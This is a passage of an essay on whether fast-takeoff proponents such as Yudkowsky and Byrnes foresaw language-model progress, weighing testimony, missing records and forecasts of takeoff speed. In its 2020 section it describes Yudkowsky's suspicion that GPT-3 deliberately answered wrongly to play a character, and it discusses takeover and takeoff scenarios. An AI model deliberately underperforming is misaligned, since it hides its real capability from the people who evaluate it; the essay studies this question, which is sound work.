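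Yudkowsky gave no date for the earlier belief, but it was about stacking transformer layers, so he can't have held it before researchers at Google introduced the transformer in 2017. The earliest known dated version is in his late 2021 chat with Ngo, where he mentioned having ideas about how to reach AGI that were not just "Stack More Layers". The belief he described to Fridman therefore began sometime in a period of about four years, and GPT-3 appeared in the third year.

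Most of that period came before GPT-3, but people had much more reason to argue about stacking layers once they had seen what GPT-3 could do. Few people outside machine translation would have cared about the question in 2017. A comment from February 2019, when OpenAI announced GPT-2, is quite possible, but so is one from the summer of 2020, which would be too late to count.

Yudkowsky plausibly held a form of claim 1 before May 2020, though the evidence is indirect. In 2017 he wrote that AlphaGo's method "obviously" does not scale to AGI. Someone who thought this of AlphaGo probably thought it of translation programs too, and would have extended it to GPT-2. However, if he "went around saying" it, people would likely remember it or there would be a record, and no one has yet pointed to an example from before GPT-3.

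Finding such a statement would help the defenders less than they might hope. Yudkowsky brought up the belief to withdraw at least part of it, because GPT-4 had gone further than he had thought possible. If he said in 2019 that transformers would stop improving well short of GPT-4, he made a risky public prediction that failed. He could still be right that more layers alone will never reach AGI. But the old statement, as he remembers it, underestimated how far language models would get, and the detour reply depends on someone having expected them to get far.

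Later in the interview, Fridman asked whether there might be an unmistakable moment at which a machine became generally intelligent, and Yudkowsky said he had been expecting more of that. He had pictured a series of separate discoveries, including the transformer, with the last one producing something clearly general. Instead, he saw what was probably GPT-3's architecture with perhaps twenty times as much computing power. He called the result "maybe just barely a general intelligence" and said he had no good word for it.

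One listener took this as an admission that AI was developing more slowly and smoothly than Yudkowsky had expected. Yudkowsky did not say that, and he might answer that a machine that approaches the threshold gradually can still shoot past it. But he was plainly treating the GPT series' progress as evidence about his older picture of how AGI would arrive, as he had in 2021 when he told Ngo that GPT-3 was some evidence for the other side. Both remarks conflict with a strict reading of claim 4, which holds that such progress is no evidence about takeoff speed.

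The interview also shows how quickly testimony can change when other people repeat it. In an online discussion soon afterwards, someone reported that Yudkowsky had told Fridman he used to think neural networks wouldn't work. Gwern Branwen asked which words showed this and which kind of neural network they referred to. The other person then added the quotation, which was about transformer layers. Anyone could check this report against the recording, but most recollections of what people at MIRI used to say can't be checked that way.

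### A comment on Facebook

A forum user named Bouchard recalled a remark that would predate all of these. In Bouchard's memory, Yudkowsky said sometime between 2014 and 2017, in a Facebook group Bouchard could not identify, that the success of deep learning had shifted his beliefs but that he still did not think neural networks were the royal road to AGI. Bouchard also recalled, less clearly, that Yudkowsky had leaned towards symbolic AI, in which programmers write explicit rules and logic.

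In a later discussion, Bouchard placed the comment in 2015 or 2016 and described the group as one about existential risk from AI. This time Bouchard wrote that Yudkowsky "said" he preferred symbolic AI, without the earlier hedge. Bouchard may have had good reasons to be surer by then, but people often drop their hedges when they retell a memory, and without the original comment nobody can tell which version is more accurate. Another participant asked for the comment and agreed that it would count against Yudkowsky's record if he had written it, but nobody has produced it.

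The first half of the memory is easy to believe because it resembles Yudkowsky's mixed verdict on AlphaGo in 2017. The half about symbolic AI is harder to match with the earlier record. In a 2008 essay, he presented logic and neural networks as two designs among many, and in its 2016 plans, MIRI took seriously the possibility that AGI would resemble existing machine learning.

If someone found the comment and it matched Bouchard's account, it would have the right date, and a Facebook group is public enough if its members can still read the post. It would be an early statement of claim 2, that AGI will come from a different kind of system, in this case anything other than a neural network. That is a bolder claim than defenders of the detour reply usually want, since most of the agents they now worry about are also neural networks. The comment would not be about text, either. Critics could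 quote it to show that Yudkowsky had backed the wrong technology, and defenders could quote it to show that he had doubts about deep learning long before GPT-3.

### Ideas too dangerous to publish

Proponents might have had accurate ideas about AI and deliberately kept them private. MIRI stopped publishing most of its research in 2018 for similar reasons, and Yudkowsky put the argument more sharply when he and Ngo discussed estimates of how much computation AGI would need, which some forecasters derive from the human brain. Yudkowsky thought anyone who knew in detail how AGI worked would find such estimates less convincing, but he did not want to supply the details. If a theory about AGI capabilities is true, he said, "it is a disservice to Earth to speak it", and if it is false, an argument based on it is unsound.

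This puts the other side in an awkward position, as Ngo and Yudkowsky both seem to have noticed. Learning more about human evolution had moved Ngo away from Yudkowsky's view. Yudkowsky replied that AIs would have advantages that humans lacked. For instance, people could keep running more and more of an AI, whereas human brains do not scale or combine that way. Ngo said that he had come to believe this argument less, too, after looking into the details. Yudkowsky kept any further details he had in mind private, and outsiders cannot weigh an argument whose main premise is secret. The danger may still be real, and a person who knew a shortcut to AGI and feared the result would be right not to publish it.

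But Yudkowsky did not always apply the rule. When Ngo asked him which mental steps were needed to invent nanotechnology, he named several, including throwing away old generalisations and finding new ways to represent a question. He hoped these would be "sufficiently useless to AI developers" to be safe. By that standard, he could have said a lot about language models.

Only claim 3 of the detour reply would have been at all dangerous for him to reveal, because an influential person who announced that text predictors were about to become widely useful might have encouraged laboratories to build bigger ones. Saying that text predictors will not become AGI gives nobody a recipe for it. At worst it saves a rival from wasting time on them, and in 2017 he had been willing to make the same sort of remark about AlphaGo. Saying that AGI will need something else is also harmless if one does not say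 what. The view that gradual progress in imitators is no guide to takeoff speed would have helped nobody build anything.

So secrecy could explain why someone kept quiet about the promise of language models, but it is a poor explanation for silence about their limits, which proponents now stress in their reply. The testimony also suggests that there was no forecast to suppress. Yudkowsky told Ngo that no predictions came to mind and that GPT-3 had arrived faster than he expected, and Bensinger wrote that neither of them had predicted it.

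In the argument about the old essays on neural networks, Vaniver had raised the possibility that Yudkowsky might have deliberately stayed silent, without claiming that he actually saw the promise of modern networks. Vaniver agreed that nobody can earn credit for a secret prediction, but found it less obvious that Yudkowsky should lose credit for not publishing one.

One of Alex Turner's two answers was that Yudkowsky had not been silent about neural networks. Someone who secretly expected them to succeed, and feared drawing attention to them, would have avoided the subject, but Yudkowsky wrote about them repeatedly and mocked their admirers. Doing that while believing the opposite would have been dishonest, and Turner did not think dishonesty was the likely explanation.

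Turner also answered that people can record a dangerous prediction without revealing it. They put the text through a hash function, which turns any text into a short string of characters, and publish only the string. When it is safe, they release the text, and anyone can run the function again to check that it gives the same string. Finding a different text that gives the same string is practically impossible, and adding random characters to the original stops outsiders from guessing it. A proponent could have used this method in 2015 to record a dated forecast about text predictors while keeping its contents secret.

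Someone could publish fifty hashed predictions that contradict one another and later reveal only the one that came true. A hash is therefore good evidence only if the forecaster says how many there are and reveals all of them. Even with this loophole, a hash is much better evidence than a memory, but no proponent is known to have revealed a hashed forecast of this kind.

Turner concluded that the absence of hashed predictions should lower one's opinion of Yudkowsky's foresight. If seeing a correct one would have raised that opinion, then not seeing one has to lower it, at least on average. Otherwise a person could expect to think better of him whatever happened. Vaniver agreed that this holds for an ideal reasoner, but not for people with limited time and attention, and described two ways of keeping score. One marks down everyone who failed to make a correct prediction, relative to those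 who made one. The other penalizes only wrong predictions, not silence. Vaniver preferred the second. Turner found the comparison interesting and wanted to think about it.

Vaniver and Turner were partly answering different questions. Vaniver's scheme is a sensible way to award credit, because nobody can forecast everything, and it would be unfair to penalize a chemist for never mentioning language models. Turner was asking what Yudkowsky believed, and Yudkowsky's silence is stronger evidence of that the more likely he was to speak. Even Vaniver's more generous scheme doesn't support the detour reply, because a proponent who says "we always expected this" is claiming credit, and both schemes give credit only for predictions that somebody can check.

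### How much silence should count

Bensinger argued that if anyone at MIRI had ever believed that alignment was hard mainly because machines are bad at language, it should be easy to find a statement to that effect from the previous twenty years. If there was none, he argued, the obvious explanation was that nobody had believed it. Critics of the detour reply can make the same argument against him. If anyone had believed that language models would become widely useful but would not matter, it should also be easy to find an old statement saying so.

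A missing document matters somewhat more for a claimed belief about why alignment is hard than for one about text prediction. MIRI wrote about the difficulty of alignment almost constantly, and it would have been strange to leave out the main reason. It seldom wrote about text prediction, so someone there could have held an opinion on the subject for years without finding an occasion to publish it.

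Some invented numbers make this clearer. Take one proponent, and suppose that before looking for documents we think there is a 30% chance that he held both claim 3 and claim 4 before GPT-3. Let *d* be the chance that, if he did hold them, he would have said so in public and someone would have found the statement by now. Assume that a person who did not hold them would never have written such a thing. If nobody finds a statement, Bayes's rule gives

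P(held | nothing found) = 0.3 × (1 − *d*) / [0.3 × (1 − *d*) + 0.7]

| How likely a believer was to leave a findable statement (*d*) | Chance that he held the view, given that nobody has found one |
|---|---|
| 80%, for someone who wrote freely and often about language | 8% |
| 50%, for someone who wrote freely about AI in general | 18% |
| 20%, for someone who kept most of his views private | 26% |

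Silence nearly rules out the defence if *d* is 80%, but if *d* is 20%, it lowers a prior of 30% only to 26%. Yudkowsky probably belongs in the middle row because he blogged openly for years, and a MIRI researcher who joined after the 2018 policy probably belongs in the bottom row.

Turner's point about hashes does lower the result, but only slightly unless hashing was a common habit. If the chance to publish a hash raises *d* for a secretive person from 20% to 35%, because a few such people would have published one, and the other numbers stay the same, the result drops from 26% to 22%.

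The admissions matter more. Suppose a proponent who had held the view would have a 10% chance of later saying he had not predicted such language ability so early, perhaps because he had forgotten or was being modest, and one who had not held it would have a 60% chance. An admission then divides the odds that he held the view by six. For the secretive proponent in the bottom row, the probability falls from 26% to about 5%. In this example, his silence lowers the probability much less than it would if he were not secretive, but his admission still makes it unlikely that he held the view.

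That calculation applies only to claims 3 and 4 held together, and only to people who made the admission or to Yudkowsky, whose answers to Ngo amount to much the same thing. Soares has made no comparable statement about what he expected of language, so the chance for him stays closer to the figures in the table. Yudkowsky's testimony on claim 1 points the other way, since he told Fridman that he used to hold it, and it would be unreasonable to doubt him merely because no one has found the posts.

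## When the detour reply was first stated, and by whom

Most parts of the detour reply were published before GPT-3, but by different people who did not share one view. Fast-takeoff proponents began to combine them after May 2020, but slowly, and several of the best-known proponents never adopted the whole reply.

### 2020: a victory and a bounty

In the summer of 2020, people with early access to GPT-3 showed it writing small working apps from a short description. Yudkowsky responded on Twitter that nobody had trained it to do this, and he claimed "this case and trend as a substantial victory of my model" over Hanson's in the foom debate. One reader who tried to spell out his reasoning thought part of it was that if extra computing power had brought this much generality, a later model might become generally intelligent quite abruptly.

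That year Yudkowsky also offered OpenAI $1,000 to explain a failure in AI Dungeon, a text-adventure game that ran on GPT-3. A player had tried to teach a character called John to recognise balanced parentheses, where every opening bracket has a matching closing one, but John kept getting it wrong. Yudkowsky pointed out that GPT-3 only predicts how a text will continue, and that a reader might expect John to fail. GPT-3 might therefore have recognised the pattern and written a wrong answer to suit the character. Yudkowsky would pay if OpenAI could tell definitively whether this had happened, but he didn't expect to have to, because he thought nobody knew what GPT-3 was "thinking".

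His readers had doubts. One tried bribing the characters, consulting mathematicians and running an imaginary Python program, which would have no reason to play dumb, and none of it worked reliably. In one attempt GPT-3 got stuck writing opening parentheses, because each one made another more likely. The reader concluded that it was closer to auto-complete than to role-play. Someone else suggested putting the same question to a clever character and a stupid one, and comparing the probabilities that GPT-3 itself gives to the right answer:

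P(correct | clever character) and P(correct | stupid character)

If GPT-3 was holding back, the clever character's figure should be clearly higher.

Yudkowsky's suspicion may have been wrong, but it continues the hidden-agent argument from before 2020 that a good imitator may contain more than its output shows. He congratulated OpenAI on a plausible example of an important kind of alignment failure, which he would have had little reason to do if he considered GPT-3 a side branch.

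In 2020, Gwern Branwen complained that OpenAI's rivals would rather tweet that GPT-3 was "just imitation intelligence" and scaling a dead end than change their plans in response to OpenAI's results. He was parodying them, but the parody only works if readers had already encountered that attitude. Those rivals were arguing about research strategy, not fast takeoff.

MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (December 2020) does not discuss GPT-3. Soares reported that his and Yudkowsky's search for foundations that avoided gradient descent had "largely failed", partly because it was moving too slowly given how soon AGI might arrive. MIRI expected its next plans to differ from the research popular elsewhere. But its list of the year's public work included Evan Hubinger's overview of eleven proposals for building safe advanced AI with roughly existing methods, so at least one MIRI researcher was preparing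 for AGI built that way.

### Late 2021: "Stack More Layers"

Yudkowsky's earliest dated remark that resembles the reply comes from the chat between Ngo and Yudkowsky in late 2021. They were discussing a forecast of how much computation AGI would need, based on an analogy with the brain. It assumed 10¹⁶ operations per training step and 10¹³ steps:

10¹⁶ × 10¹³ = 10²⁹ operations

which is about 300,000 times what OpenAI used for GPT-3. Yudkowsky distrusted the figure because he had ideas for reaching AGI that were not "just scaling up Stack More Layers".

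That remark suggests another route to AGI without ruling out the existing one. Yudkowsky went further when Ngo objected that it was hard to give neural networks more computing power while they were running. He said that designs with this problem are "liable to need better versions invented of them", plausibly before anyone could reach general intelligence by scaling. This is a hedged form of claim 2, that AGI will come from a different kind of system.

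Yudkowsky came closer to claim 4, that gradual progress in language models is no evidence about takeoff speed, when Ngo asked how GPT-3 compared with a person at the 10th percentile of intelligence. He said that AI had learned "a subhumanly shallow kind of thinking", and that once a machine can do something at all, it can soon do more of it than the whole human species. In his view, GPT-3 therefore covered more subjects than the person, but "the breadth doesn't add up because it lacks the depth". If he was right, later models could write acceptably about more and more subjects without getting any closer to doing science. Asked for clear-cut things that the person could do and GPT-3 could not, he suggested inventing a handaxe without ever having seen one. Ngo doubted that people at the 10th percentile invent handaxes. Yudkowsky later suggested six-digit multiplication, which he thought the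 person could do after some paid training.

The detour reply requires an explanation of how a machine could impress people year after year without approaching AGI, and this provides one. The explanation extends his 2017 argument that the tasks machines manage early tend to be easier than people thought. But he gave it eighteen months after GPT-3 had shown the breadth it was meant to explain.

He also had an argument for sudden change that did not require a detour. He told Ngo that complicated systems often contain thresholds as well as smooth trends. He said humanity had crossed one with "communication or culture or whatever", and he also expected "some weird thresholds" in the history of AI. Under this argument, a language model could be the system that crosses one. Ngo replied that people would smooth the effects by doing whatever the machines could not yet do.

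In an exchange with Christiano from around the same time, Yudkowsky guessed that a network of GPT-3's size could translate between Chinese and English like a native speaker, if somebody found the right way to train it. He thought this might not even require the "key architectural changes" he suspected were necessary to go beyond GPT-3 in other ways. Christiano wanted firmer predictions, so that in five years they wouldn't each just say that events looked like evidence for his own view. Five years have now passed, but Yudkowsky gave no date for the translator and did not name the changes, so there is little to check against what happened.

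In November 2021, MIRI announced the Visible Thoughts Project, which asked writers to produce long text adventures like those in AI Dungeon, with notes on the thinking behind each step. The notes were meant for training language models to write out their reasoning where people could read it. MIRI offered $200,000 in prizes and another $1 million to anyone who could do this work at scale. It might have funded the project as a hedge even if it thought language models would probably stop short of AGI, but it is unlikely to have offered that much if it was certain they would. The project also anticipated later "chain of thought" models more closely than any forecast MIRI had published.

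### 2022: fumbling to AGI

Ngo had criticised Yudkowsky for dwelling so long on recursive self-improvement. On 12 June 2022, Soares and Bensinger responded in *Why all the fuss about recursive self-improvement?* Soares outlined the post, Bensinger expanded it and Soares edited the result.

They thought Yudkowsky's top guess before deep learning had been a "seed AI", a program that understands its own source code and rewrites it. That is easy to believe, because according to *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, the institute was asking for money on its website in 2006 to build one. But they said MIRI talked about self-improvement so much mainly because it was arguing with people such as the futurist Ray Kurzweil, who expected computing power to keep growing at its usual pace even after AIs had joined the research. Self-improvement was a simple way to show why a sufficiently smart AI would soon leave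 people far behind.

They then said that over the previous decade they had come to think that people might "fumble their way to AGI" and that AGI could do remarkable things before it had improved itself much. This conflicts with the detour reply because it allows that existing, poorly understood methods might lead to AGI. Soares had raised a similar possibility in 2018, before GPT-3, in a remark about reaching AGI through huge amounts of gradient descent.

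Christiano answered in the comments that events were moving closer to his view. Programs that wrote mediocre code were already making engineers a little faster, so he expected AI to start improving AI at about the same time as it took on other ordinary work. He recalled Yudkowsky's older suggestion that people are bad programmers because they lack a "codic cortex", a part of the brain specialised for code, which a machine might have. The systems that actually wrote code had instead learned human styles and used human tools. Christiano thought AI would begin speeding up its own progress gradually and well before takeoff, so he saw nothing special about the point at which each improvement leads to more than one other (*k* above 1).

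Soares said his view rested on AI crossing some threshold other than self-improvement, like the one that humans crossed and chimpanzees did not. One reason was that an AI able to do one science would probably have what it needed to do all the others. He guessed that he and Yudkowsky had sometimes confused the two kinds of threshold, and apologized. He also thought self-improvement would start more easily in a cleanly designed mind than in a huge opaque one, so self-improvement might not matter until late. His case for fast takeoff therefore still works if AGI turns out to be a language model.

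In an undated comment, a reader of the post gave a better argument for claim 4 than Soares had. Christiano holds that competitive industries rarely see big jumps, because many firms are already looking for each improvement. The reader suggested that the AI industry might be pursuing "a specific style of shallow deployable intelligence", while real AGI was a deeper kind that earned little until it was nearly complete. Few firms would then work on AGI, so it could still arrive in a leap. The reader found the opposite equally plausible.

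### 2023: plateaus and breakthroughs

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and GPT-4 in March 2023, so anyone writing about the limits of language models that spring had seen them answer exam questions and write working programs.

Yudkowsky became less inclined to call language models a detour. In *Time* magazine that March, he called for governments to shut down large computing clusters and cap the size of training runs, which makes most sense if a bigger model of the current kind might be dangerous. He had just told Lex Fridman that GPT-4 had gone further than he expected the approach to go. In a TED talk in April, he made a "wild guess" that AI smarter than humanity would arrive after "zero to two more breakthroughs the size of transformers". In 2011 he had guessed that it would take about ten more big insights. Breakthroughs and insights are not strictly comparable, but "zero" allows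 for the possibility that scaling up language models would be enough, without another breakthrough.

In the same month, Steven Byrnes published a post on AI doom from what he called an "LLM-plateau-ist" perspective. He expected language models to level off before they became dangerous, and some other kind of AI to cause disaster. He was making claim 1, that language models will stop short of AGI, while still taking fast takeoff seriously. In 2019 he had been much less sure of that claim.

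People who took this position meant different things by it. One commenter separated three versions: that scaling up today's design will not produce AGI, that no transformer trained only to model language will become AGI, and that no transformer language model will, however it is trained. Someone else accepted roughly all three, but thought that what was missing was "not too different from what's being deployed right now", and declined to describe it. This person also allowed that a big enough language model might contain a generally intelligent inner optimizer. On this view, language models are close to the path to AGI. Another commenter, writing about GPT-3 some time after its release, said that GPT would extract the shallow patterns from text "and then basically stop", and labelled this a "retro- / pre-diction", acknowledging that the claim was partly hindsight.

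### Byrnes's case in 2025

By June 2025 AI companies were also rewarding language models for solving problems, and the models were doing much more useful work. That month Byrnes published *Foom & Doom 1*. He guessed that more than 95% of the people working on AI safety and governance saw language models as being on a smooth path to superintelligence. His argument against them runs as follows:

1. Language models get almost all of their power from imitating human text. This makes them useful quickly, but existing human knowledge sets a ceiling. Byrnes expects that no language model will ever found a company and take it to $1 billion a year in revenue without human help.
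2. People can do such things. The human cortex is a fairly uniform learning system, and a single brain design, without modification, went on to invent farming and rockets. So there is a powerful way of learning that nobody has yet worked out.
3. It needs little computation. Byrnes guesses that one gaming graphics card could train a human-level mind from scratch, with about a thousandth of the computation that went into GPT-4.
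4. A machine that does not imitate people gets none of their knowledge for free. It has to work its way up, as the game-playing program AlphaZero did, so it will look useless beside language models until its makers have nearly finished.
5. From the point where it looks impressive, superintelligence is only 0 to 30 person-years of research away, and two years at most. Byrnes contrasts this with the scenario *AI 2027*, which puts the same gap at millions of person-years.

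He concludes that superintelligence will probably appear in a world much like ours, with better chatbots. He calls the curves that relate computation to performance in language models "just irrelevant". This is the full detour reply, and he states claims 1, 2 and 4 plainly. Claim 3, that language models would become widely capable first, was by then an observation rather than a prediction.

Much of Byrnes's argument revives Yudkowsky's side of the foom debate, including the small team, the comparison with chimpanzees and the human-level mind on a home computer. Byrnes drops recursive self-improvement because he thinks the decisive jump will be over by the time an AI is good at AI research. His most important addition is the fourth step. Yudkowsky had said that an almost-right design is almost useless, and Byrnes gives a reason why progress towards the right design might go unnoticed when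 machines are already fluent.

One sympathetic reader called the argument "just obviously correct" and wondered how he had missed it. Another asked how it differed from what MIRI had long been saying. The first reader agreed that many of the points were old, but said that MIRI had lately seemed to think language models might lead to AGI, and that talk about these models had drawn attention away from the older argument.

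Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, made the most detailed objections. He expected weaker versions of the new method to come first, probably combined with language models, and to run on huge clusters more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming card. A simple idea can also take years to develop. He thought one could explain the core of a modern language model in 30 pages, yet the field had needed many years of research to work it out.

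He also put numbers on the comparison with Go. Suppose that each tenfold increase in computation moves a program up by *s* standard deviations of human ability. To climb *d* standard deviations, it needs

10^(*d*/*s*)

times as much computation. Greenblatt placed a skilled player about 2 standard deviations above the median and a strongly superhuman program at 7.5, so *d* is 5.5. He estimated *s* at roughly 2 to 4 for AlphaZero, and the climb at 30 to 300 times the computation. For AI in general he expected about 1.2 near the top of the human range. Over the same distance, that rate would require about 38,000 times as much.

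If Byrnes is right about the gaming card, existing data centres could supply 38,000 times more computing power almost at once, but nobody could do so quickly if the new method starts out needing a large data centre. Much of the disagreement about speed therefore depends on his third step, which he did not defend in the post. Another reader doubted that step because the brain has around 100 trillion connections, and storing even one byte for each would take far more memory than a gaming card has.

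Another objection was that evolution keeps a change only if it is useful at the time, so the brain's method of learning should consist of parts, perhaps twenty, that each helped on their own. An AI with only a few of these parts should therefore already be somewhat clever. Byrnes replied that such an AI would do nothing language models could not already do, so nobody would be impressed until most of the parts were in place. His critic could not see why so few parts would then remain to be found. A third reader sided with Byrnes and compared copying the brain to copying a modern steam engine piece by piece, where the copy may not run until the last piece is in.

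In an imperfect analogy, Byrnes compared language models to older Go programs and the new method to AlphaGo. Greenblatt observed that language models would then automate much human work before the new method overtook them, which would take a year or two and vast computing resources. That takeoff would still be fast, but it would not fit the "brain in a box in a basement" scenario.

Later developments challenge the first step most. A reader asked about rewarding a language model for answers that a computer can check, such as proofs, since this might take the model beyond what people know. Byrnes had already listed such training among the things that would not be enough, "not soon, not ever", but he did not argue the point there. In August 2026 LessWrong users were still discussing a post titled *LLMs are (still) mostly powered by imitative learning, not RL*. A month earlier, Byrnes had added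 a note to his own post, arguing that language models improved through a long series of small steps because they depend on data and computation, and that a brain-like AI would not need such a series.

### Where MIRI stands

On the website for their 2025 book, MIRI's leaders Yudkowsky and Soares, unlike Byrnes, leave open whether language models can reach superintelligence. The fictional AI that destroys humanity in the book resembles the AI industry's 2025 systems more than the basement project imagined in 2011, since it is a company's reasoning model running on an enormous cluster, with a few new abilities added.

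Byrnes suggests one reason to be careful with public warnings of this sort. People worried about AI spent decades talking about a future technology, and almost nobody listened until the message was about chatbots everyone could see. He calls the popular version "a mutant cousin of our message". MIRI's emphasis on language models may therefore partly reflect what the public will listen to. But an organisation that campaigns against the next large training run cannot easily also say that such runs won't lead to AGI.

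| Date | Statement | Progress already visible | Earlier statement it continues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Yudkowsky counts GPT-3 as a victory over Hanson | GPT-3 writing small apps | His defence of general methods in the foom debate |
| Late 2021 | Yudkowsky has other ideas for reaching AGI and calls GPT-3 shallow | GPT-3; programs that help write code | The ten missing insights (2011) and the argument about easy tasks (2017) |
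| June 2022 | Soares and Bensinger allow that people may fumble to AGI | Much larger language models; pictures made from captions | Soares on gradient descent (2018) |
| April 2023 | Yudkowsky guesses zero to two more breakthroughs | ChatGPT and GPT-4 | The ten missing insights, much reduced |
| April 2023 | Byrnes expects language models to level off | ChatGPT and GPT-4 | Loosely, his 2019 guess that other architectures would get there |
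| June 2025 | Byrnes gives the detour reply in full | Language models rewarded for solving problems | Yudkowsky's basement and desktop computer (2008–2011) |

### Waiting for a new paradigm

Scott Alexander's 2026 essay on Astral Codex Ten is aimed at people who think AGI needs a new paradigm and is therefore far away. He applies Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that whatever has lasted *a* years so far will last about *a* more. In the form that matches his figures, the chance of waiting longer than another *t* years is

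*a* / (*a* + *t*)

This gives a 50% chance that a breakthrough made *a* years ago will be followed by another of the same size within *a* years, and a 25% chance within *a*/3 years. Transformers are nine years old, so the next idea of that size has a 25% chance of arriving within three years. Modern deep learning is sixteen years old, so the same chance applies to the next five years or so. Alexander adds that most of the time between the transformer and ChatGPT went into scaling up, and that the leading companies have already done that.

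The answer depends heavily on how big the missing idea is. If it is as big as neural networks, which Alexander dates to the 1950s, *a* is about 70 and the 25% point is more than twenty years away. In 2025, one of Byrnes's readers raised a similar doubt, noting that neuroscience is an old field and has not found the brain's core algorithm. Someone answered that the necessary computers had only just become cheap. A training run with about as much computation as a brain performs in a lifetime, roughly the amount used to train GPT-3, cost around $200,000 at the time and might cost $30,000 five years later. Byrnes says "probably 5 to 25 years", and thinks that even 25 would call for urgent preparation.

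Alexander's last argument is a bigger threat to the detour reply. He expects companies to keep scaling language models for as long as that works. If scaling stops working, he expects them to try the alternatives they already have until one succeeds, and progress to resume from the same point at about the same rate. The trend in language models would then be a good guide to AGI even if AGI was not a language model. In that case, claims 1 and 2 would be true, but claim 4 would be false.

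Byrnes had in effect answered this a year earlier. Learning methods turn computation into ability at different rates, and he noted that the curves for transformers and an older kind of network differ. He also expects the new method to come from researchers playing with small models and publishing what they find, whether or not the big companies have run into trouble. Transformers overtook the older network without a sudden leap to superintelligence, which favours Alexander. But both were learning to predict text, and Byrnes is describing a machine that learns in another way.

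By late 2026, systems built on language models often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they do a growing share of the research at the companies that make them. The Riemann hypothesis, which Byrnes had cited in 2025 as a problem that a million dollars and eternal fame had not been enough to solve, was proved with AI that November. These results are hard to reconcile with his expectation that language models would remain ordinary productivity aids, like code editors, though they fall short of running a billion-dollar company alone. If another method still brought a sudden leap in 2027, Byrnes could fairly claim to have predicted it in 2025, five years after GPT-3.
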